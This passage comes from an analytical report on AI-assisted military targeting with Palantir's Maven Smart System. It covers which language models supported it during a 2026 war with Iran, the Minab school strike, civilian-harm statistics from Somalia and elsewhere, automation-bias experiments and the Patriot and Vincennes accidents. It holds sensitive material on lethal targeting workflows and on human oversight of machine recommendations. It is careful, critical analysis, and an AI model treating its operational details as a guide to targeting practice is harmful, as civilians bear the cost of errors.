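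In his official declaration of June 2026, Stanley credited a different model, Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. He wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" had enabled the 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, and called them a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", according to The Debrief. The declaration supported the Justice Department's request that a judge dismiss a lawsuit against xAI, so Stanley had reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was suing the company for running gas turbines without permits at a plant that powers its data centres.

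His wording also does not rule out the use of other models. He credited MSS workflows with the strikes but did not explain how operators had used Grok in those workflows. Spill notes that he gave no specific dates for Grok's use. According to The Decoder, he described Grok elsewhere in the declaration as one of four models supporting critical operations on classified networks.

Claude and Grok could both have been running in MSS when the war began, but the evidence for Claude is stronger. CSIS wrote in June that Anthropic had powered the platform's language functions "to date". It also quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models in classified systems. This suggests that Grok did not play a large role in the first four days. Claude probably did most of the language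 work at the start, and Stanley credited a model that arrived later, or played a smaller part, with the results of the whole system. However, the press reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and confirming which model handled which request would require the classified logs.

The Pentagon had meanwhile begun to replace Anthropic. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI and Google, to provide AI on classified networks. In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that MSS now included models from xAI and OpenAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. His statement answers the question CSIS had left open in June. The military therefore changed language models during a war, and analysts who had learned where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong could not assume that another model would make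 the same mistakes.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Erfan cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The public account of the target data behind this strike is more detailed than for any other strike of the war. Most of it comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies, and the Pentagon has been slow to make its inquiry public.

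The evidence for stale data is the strongest. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 the site was fenced off, the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt, according to Just Security. Yet in February 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still marked the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that coding to produce coordinates without checking it against recent images. The building was on an American target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carried the Washington Post's reporting.

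The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The military already had the correct information, but it did not reach the record used by the officers who planned the strike, so more data would not have helped them.

Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association. Semafor's sources likewise blamed the people who had built the list. CNN has reported a more serious human error than overlooking a playground. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of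 date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If that is correct, people approved the strike after a warning that their information might be wrong.

The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site before the attack, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. A specialist might have caught the mistake.

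There is much less evidence of machine error. No published account describes a computer-vision model mistaking the school for a military building, and a strike on a fixed site from a database does not need a detection. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays media claims that Maven took over the wrong classification from the database, in which case the error would already have been in the data. The Arms Control Association writes that the site ended up on an "AI-generated target list", but says in the same article that AI's role in the strike is unclear.

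The more plausible criticism of the software is that it failed to warn users. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Palantir's 2023 brochure had advertised warnings about stale intelligence, but Central Command may never have switched them on, or they may not have covered the old label. It is also unclear whether the database warnings that CNN described ever appeared on an MSS screen.

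After the strike, Palantir added a function to MSS that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies people have missed. The addition proves little about fault, since companies often add safeguards after an accident whoever was to blame, though Erfan treats it as close to an admission. It does show that Palantir thought such a check was feasible. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was making civilian protection central to its case to Washington.

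The inquiry might settle some of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the findings in April, and on 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In early July the investigation was still with Central Command. Cohen's sources said leaders had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years. Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews, although other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran and could have used the lessons. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the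 report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

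## What records of civilian harm can show

An inquiry into the school at Minab can explain one strike, but finding out whether AI-assisted targeting tends to kill more or fewer civilians requires comparing many. Shabibi (2026) tried to do this for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an analysis for the news site The Intercept and for Airwars, a British group that records reports of civilians harmed in air strikes. According to Manson, Project Maven's computer-vision models reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

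### Somalia before and after Maven

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises his figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

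Deaths more than tripled, but deaths per strike rose by about a third. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and 19 from the rise in deaths per strike.

The number of strikes that harmed anyone is small, at about nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the later ones (one in five). If the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two rates in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to attribute to chance.

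Airwars draws on official statements, Somali news reports, photographs, videos and social media posts, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. It grades a report of civilian harm as "confirmed" if a military has accepted responsibility, "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and a strike probably took place nearby, and "weak" if it has only one source. Shabibi seems to have included some weak reports. His two minimums total 104 deaths in four years, while Airwars's minimum for the whole period since 2007 was 92, according to the 2025 Antiwar.com article *At Least 12 Somali Civilians*.

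Some of the strikes may not have been American. *Back Again* (2023), a study that used Airwars data, counted 329 likely US strikes in Somalia, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245. The other 84 could have been undeclared military strikes, CIA strikes or strikes by another country. A critic writing for Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, objected that Airwars sometimes inferred an American role from general references to "international partners". Africa Command told Airwars that it had no part in 21 alleged events in 2019. If all 21 are among the 153, removing them would raise the later rate to 0.60 deaths per strike if none of them killed a civilian, or lower it to 0.44 if each killed one.

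The official count is much lower. In 2019 Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, on the same day that Amnesty International alleged 14 deaths in five of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The command has since admitted that its strikes killed four civilians in the two years after Maven arrived. A strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 killed two of them, a woman and her young daughter. The command said at the time that it had killed five "terrorists", and corrected this only a year later, according to The Intercept (2019).

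A military review of the El Buur strike found that analysts had felt pressure to launch it as quickly as possible, according to 1619 Education. They disagreed about who was in the vehicle and how many people it carried. It is not publicly known whether Maven was running on that video, but the analysts' doubts should have been enough to stop the attack.

### The rules changed too

In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also increased its use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians, with or without Maven. Statisticians call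 such a change a confounder, because its effect cannot be separated from Maven's. The new rules also covered about eight months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

Shabibi names these other causes, and also points out that a programme meant to find more targets and speed up attacks would be expected to increase strikes. If Maven made more strikes possible, it contributed to civilian deaths even if no individual strike became more dangerous. But the number of strikes in Somalia has mostly varied with who was president. Barack Obama ordered 48 in eight years and Joe Biden 51 in four, while Trump ordered 63 in 2019 alone and at least 96 in 2025, by Antiwar.com's count. Strikes in Somalia fell under Biden even as Maven spread through the whole military.

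The 2017 version of Maven was also poorly suited to increasing the number of strikes. Its first operators in Somalia disconnected it for a time, and most of its detections were wrong. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

These models predate the Maven Smart System in its present form. Kraus writes that early users usually saw the detections in whatever software they already used to watch drone video. Work on a dedicated platform began only in 2018, and the 18th Airborne Corps started testing MSS for targeting in 2020, after Shabibi's second period had ended. His figures therefore cannot show whether MSS makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians.

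A similar comparison could just as easily favour the software. In 2025, when Central Command had been using Maven in combat for over a year, American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in Yemen in seven weeks. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths, according to its *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is about 0.22 deaths per strike, less than half the later rate in Somalia. The lower rate doesn't show that Maven reduced civilian deaths, because the targets, the weapons and the way of counting strikes were different. The Pentagon accepted 148 deaths from two of the attacks, on a port and a detention centre.

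Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His figures are not evidence that AI increased harm either, though readers may infer that from the headline. He says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir told him that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians. His article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

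### The van at Barisha

Manson's reporting links one Maven detection to specific deaths. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. According to *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of Shabibi's article (2026), Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

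The vehicle was a van carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and his cousin Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

The detection was correct, but the commander still had to decide whether the people in the van were a threat. The Pentagon said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR, the American public broadcaster, sued for the military's confidential 2020 report and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). Troops watched the van drive 165 metres towards them and did nothing to turn it back. An aircraft then fired across the road 15 to 20 metres in front of it. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

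At the same speed, the van would have covered those 165 metres in about 25 seconds. That left little time to find out who was in it, but enough to fire a warning while it was further away. NPR does not mention Maven, and Shabibi does not say when the model detected the van. The troops would have had more time to warn the driver if the model had detected the van early, but a late detection may have added to their alarm. Without Maven, the troops might have missed the van entirely or not seen it until it was much closer.

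The evidence that the men were combatants was thin. A pilot took explosions after the first hit as a sign of weapons on board, but the investigators could not establish what had exploded. One contributor to their report recommended a top-secret annex with any intelligence on the men, and Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. The investigators do not appear to have contacted Barakat before they dismissed his account.

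Central Command opened a second review after NPR's reporting. In the summer of 2024, it said it was "nearing the end" of the review and would make a final decision on whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). The Pentagon has never released the result.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The US military has accepted that it killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, but it has not accepted that AI had any part in his death. On the night of 2 February 2024, he was standing a few metres from a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, when an American missile hit the car. The strike was part of an attack on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped to narrow down the targets.

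The military found in late 2024 that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. A July 2025 Pentagon report confirmed the death of one man. His family received a two-line letter of condolence but no payment, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) combines Moore's statement with these admissions and suggests that al-Rawi may be the first civilian any military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike.

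A Central Command spokesperson told the investigators that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but also that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if the command cannot tell which strikes used Maven, finding no sign of it in one of them is very weak evidence that it wasn't used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and has not found one that examines the technology used to select the target.

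Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, took the second answer to mean that the military keeps no record of how it assessed its targets. That may go too far, because the records could be in a classified system that the spokesperson could not search or was not allowed to discuss. In either case, al-Rawi's family cannot find out how the military assessed the target.

Proof that Maven had found the car would not establish that Maven caused his death, because the car may have been what the analysts thought it was. Central Command said it had found no errors in the vetting or in the estimate of harm to bystanders. If the analysts were right about the car, the questions are whether anyone looked for people in the street just before the missile hit, and whether they could have seen him.

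### Records that would allow a comparison

The Pentagon could make a proper comparison possible by tagging every strike with the part AI played in it and the version of the model. A yes-or-no tag would not be enough, because "AI-assisted" covers anything from finding the target to choosing the aircraft.

Congress already requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties each year, and that report could note which strikes used AI. But the report covers allegations of harm, so it would show how many harmful strikes used AI, not how many harmless ones did. Researchers need both numbers to calculate a rate. They also need to know the rules of engagement, the kind of target, whether people lived nearby and how long the staff had to decide. Otherwise, Maven would look more dangerous than it is if a staff used it mainly for strikes on moving vehicles in towns.

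The Somalia strikes would have been too few to show whether the software changed the rate of civilian harm, even if every strike had been tagged correctly. A study would need roughly 700 strikes with the software and 700 comparable ones without it to have a good chance of detecting a real rise from one strike in seven harming civilians to one in five. Shabibi had 217 strikes in all. The war with Iran, with 13,000 targets, may be large enough if staff handled a fair number of them without AI.

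Strike records alone would still leave out the errors that people caught. Logs of rejected detections would show how often analysts overruled a model, and whether they did so less often when they were busy. Records of cancelled strikes would show how often a late check, by a person or a machine, kept civilians alive. Airwars cannot count those cases because nobody was hurt.

Much of this information probably already exists in the analysts' corrections that developers use for retraining, the Target Workbench's log and NGA's labels on machine-made intelligence. Officials could let cleared outside researchers link these records to the findings on civilian harm without publishing details of any target. But as Hudson pointed out in July 2026, no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting, even after a strike causes grave harm to civilians.

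## What experiments and air-defence accidents show about approving machine advice

Strike records rarely show how carefully someone checked a detection before approving a target. Experiments can show this because the researchers know which advice was wrong, but nobody has published one on MSS. The most similar studies used simpler tasks, and the most similar accidents involved air-defence crews who had only moments to judge a computer's information about an aircraft.

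Psychologists define automation bias as relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A person may act on a false label or overlook something because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. Critics of click-through approval mostly worry that people will accept false labels.

### Random advice about a drone strike

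In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each image as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random, half the time, so its advice was worthless. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they never found out whether their answers or the robot's were right.

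When the robot disagreed with them, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their answers in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The 423 people tested online did so in 67 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. People mostly gave way when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who did not. Participants were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

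Whether a person is wrong to give way to a machine depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose the person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability h, the machine does so with probability m, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the person is right with probability h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]. If h is 72 per cent and the robot answers at random, the person is right in 72 per cent of disagreements, so people should have kept their answers. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, the person would have been right in only 22 per cent of disagreements, and giving way would have been sensible. Bloomberg's figures for recognising tanks were 84 per cent for soldiers and about 60 per cent for Maven. If those figures measured yes-or-no answers of this kind, the soldier would be right in 78 per cent of disagreements.

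The participants could not check their memory because the symbols had gone, whereas an analyst using MSS can usually return to the image. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not recruit soldiers. Their experiments show how readily people defer to a machine when they can no longer check the evidence. An approver who sees a label and coordinates but never opens the image may be in a similar position.

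### Identifying aircraft, from the public to West Point

In a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

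Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, which should have been about half of them. If hardly anyone switched when the advice agreed with them, participants switched in roughly 45 per cent of disagreements, not far below the rate in Holbrook's laboratory.

People with a middling level of AI background were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. But the average participant scored 2.65 out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing. A trained imagery analyst would have much more knowledge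 to weigh against the machine's advice.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9 per cent. These percentages seem to cover all rounds with AI advice, including those where it was right. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the public about 18 per cent.

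The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. The cadets' result is encouraging, but the study cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also students answering a 12-minute survey for a small course credit, rather than operators tired from a night shift.

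Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. They write that they counted only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their analysis seems to include rounds where the two matched. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 rounds with advice in total, and the analysis covers 516. If matching rounds were included, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. True aversion was therefore probably far below 45 per cent.

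### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, is the newest study and the closest to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that more detailed information removed the difference and that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars have assumed automation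 bias in targeting without testing for it, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These results are the best evidence against the belief that soldiers automatically defer to a targeting machine. They are weaker evidence that soldiers catch its errors, because the study compared responses to human and machine advice. If participants had approved 90 per cent of the strikes proposed by humans and 80 per cent of those proposed by the machine, they would have shown aversion to the machine while still approving most of its proposals. Extra detail helps if the target is real, but a convincing explanation of a false target could make people more willing to approve it.

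A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were studying them, and pointed to reports that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an AI system that searches data for suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, commanders made the more important choice before any operator looked at a screen, and an experiment on individual operators would miss it.

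Australian researchers found that trainee officers largely ignored machine labels. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes experiments from 2024 in which 81 trainees controlled a simulated remote gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had correct labels like those of computer-vision software, some had incorrect ones, and others had none. The trainees were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision.

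The trainees had reasons to ignore the labels. They could see the person for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations where people are confident in what they see. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Ignoring the labels did not make the trainees accurate. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help.

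People also say they distrust machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But participants who deferred to the robot without noticing would not have reported doing so.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, crews saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator who saw a missile icon was therefore seeing the computer's interpretation.

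Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets, of which nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the units wrongly attacked about one flight in 20,000, but 18 per cent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. This is the base-rate effect again, since friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

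The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design would be needed under a heavy missile attack but did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also blamed poor links, which could leave a battery "very much alone", and the electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft, which had already performed badly in exercises. It warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Automation bias was one of several contributors, and even a sceptical operator would have lacked some of the information needed to prove the computer wrong.

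Hawley attributes this trust to how the Army trained and staffed its crews. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this. The Army drilled crews in routines, often put inexperienced people in key positions, and encouraged crews to fire early and trust the system "without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had weakened. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do.

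An MSS analyst could be in a similar position if NGA knew that a model confused lorries with launchers in snow but recorded this only on a model card the analyst never saw. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot. According to Hawley, it also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. Such training would give them practice in rejecting the computer's answer, which routine drills had not given them.

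### The Vincennes and the opposite mistake

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The passengers might have lived if the crew had trusted the system more.

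Kahn and colleagues present the case as a warning about algorithm aversion, but crew members can also act against correct information because they are busy, already expect an attack and fail to take it in. More confidence in the computer would help crew members who see the information but disbelieve it. Those who fail to take it in need a clearer display or a colleague whose job is to look for contrary evidence. We therefore can't conclude from this case that people should generally trust machines more, or from the Patriot shootings that they should generally trust them less.

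### What carries over to a target queue

The table compares conditions in the Patriot units and MSS with those in the two experiments that measured how often people deferred to wrong advice.

| Condition | Experiments by Holbrook and by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues | Patriot in 2003 | Target queue in MSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 or 10 seconds for aircraft; no limit in the drone task | Very short | Seconds to weeks |
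| When the machine's answer appears | After the person's first answer | Before the person's judgement | Usually before the person's judgement |
| Wrong advice | About half the time | Rare | Varies with the model and place |
| Feedback | Only in aircraft practice rounds | Little evidence of errors in training | Usually late or absent |
| People checking | One | A small crew | Often several |

In both sets of experiments, people had to give their own answer before seeing the machine's. MSS users typically see a box and label first, so they may look for features that confirm a label such as "launcher" instead of working out for themselves what the object is. The experiments could therefore understate automation bias in MSS. The Australian trainees saw the labels from the start and still ignored them, but they were watching a person at fairly close range in a simple scene, whereas an MSS user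 may be looking at a small vehicle in a satellite image.

People may also be less likely to catch a machine's errors when those errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose 10 in every 100 of a model's labels are false and analysts catch 80 per cent of those, so two get through. If a better model gets only 2 in every 100 wrong, but analysts check less carefully and catch only 30 per cent of the errors, an average of 1.4 get through. The better model makes 80 per cent fewer errors, but only 30 per cent fewer reach the next stage.

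Feedback could keep analysts alert. In many laboratory studies, participants find out the right answer after each decision, so they can learn how reliable the machine is, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. An analyst who accepts a lorry as a launcher learns of the mistake only if someone recognises the wreck and tells her. If she rejects a real launcher, she may never find out. Commanders could provide some of this feedback in exercises by putting detections with known answers into the queue and showing analysts their scores.

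Other differences favour MSS. A Patriot crew could die if it hesitated over a real missile, so it had a strong reason to trust the computer. Most people who approve targets in MSS are not under attack, and much of their time pressure comes from the pace their commanders set. They can often wait for another image, especially when the target is a building.

Several people usually check a target, but their judgements are not independent if they look at the same picture and can see that a colleague has already accepted the label. If three reviewers each had the cadets' 8 per cent chance of following wrong advice and judged independently, all three would accept only about one false label in 2,000. If the second and third simply followed the first, they would accept about one in 12. Extra reviewers are most useful when they bring different evidence or examine the image before they learn what others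 decided.

None of these experiments tests what happens when the software leaves something off the screen. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between a commander who gives too much weight to a recommended target and one who starts looking after an AI-enabled workflow has already narrowed his options. The second commander could study every displayed target carefully and still miss a better option, or a family that no model had marked.

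Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive AI advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. Because MSS users can switch data layers on and off, a second analyst could examine an image with the detections hidden, record a judgement and then compare it with the system's label. This would take time, so staff might reserve it for unfamiliar objects or targets near civilians. It would also work only if commanders acted on the doubts it raised. Before the strike on the school at Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date.

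## Whether a click can count as human judgement

A commander who bypasses a warning still approves the target, and the software can record that approval exactly as it would record one made after an hour of study. Critics of click-through approval worry that the record doesn't show how much thought went into the decision. They argue that software selects the small share of millions of objects that an approver sees, that she still receives too many to spend much time on each, and that the screen makes it easier to agree than to refuse. They conclude that she can give every approval the rules require and contribute almost nothing to the choice of targets.

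In July 2026, Hudson argued that someone who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising meaningful independent judgement. He did not claim that AI chose every target in Iran, or that every strike it supported was unlawful. Craig Jones, an expert on how militaries organise strikes, says MSS has made decisions "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought", according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The war amplified long-standing concerns, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted a month after it began.

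In *Minab School Strike*, Shrivastav summarizes Bloomberg's reporting that participants in the Pentagon's internal inquiry into the strike blamed excessive reliance on AI, along with old intelligence, haste and cuts to civilian-protection staff. The inquiry is still unpublished, as Chennamkulath (2026) notes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, so these are officials' accounts of it. Bivens makes a much weaker case, treating the Pentagon's refusal to say whether Maven was involved at Minab as proof that it was. The refusal isn't evidence either way, because the Pentagon also declined to give examples of what Maven did well in the war.

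### What the approver never sees

Defenders of MSS can answer that some person or system has to select what approvers see. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Before MSS, what reached an approver depended on which feed an analyst happened to have open, and that was not much better than having a model filter the images.

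People can also choose badly when they have plenty of time. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after staff had followed a car for hours. A Lawfare article about Minab mentions the case and argues that the presence of AI in the targeting process is not the problem.

An approver still has no easy way to find what a filter has left out, even though filtering is an old practice. In the Minab case, an analyst's 2019 note about changes to the site was not in the main database, so an approver could have studied the target's file for an hour without finding it. To learn of the changes, she would have had to ask for a new image or look the place up. The school had a public website with photographs of its pupils. The critics have a strong case here, although the fault they describe lay in the databases at least as much as in MSS.

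### Where the saved time goes

The complaint about time is harder to judge, because staff used to spend so little of it on analysis. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that analysts once spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it, according to CSIS. On his estimate, a case that took two hours would have included 3.6 minutes of analysis. If MSS gathered the data instantly and staff spent ten minutes analysing it, they would finish 12 times as fast and think for nearly three times as long. If they spent 45 seconds, the pace one targeting officer estimated for himself, they would think for about a fifth as long as before.

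Cukor was speaking loosely, but the sum shows why a faster process can involve more thought or less. Commanders decide whether to use the saved time on difficult cases or on more targets. In Iran they seem to have chosen more targets. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, boasted of "more than twice as much per day of strikes" as in earlier conflicts of that scale, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. He also spoke of 2,000 strikes in 48 hours. Stanley's court declaration gave 96 hours for 2,000 targets, so Sankar overstated the rate by a factor of two, unless he was including Israeli strikes or counting several strikes on one target.

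Even with a high daily total, some approvals may have been unhurried. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House count of 13,000 targets included 1,450 in Iran's industrial base. Factories stay in one place, so staff could have checked them weeks before the war. Nobody has published how long approvers spent on any kind of target, but accounts from Bloomberg's sources of the final days before the attack suggest that it was often very little.

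### What a click records

Accounts of MSS by officers, Palantir and sympathetic analysts contain several more replies, supported mostly by evidence from exercises and product documents.

| Reply | What supports it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
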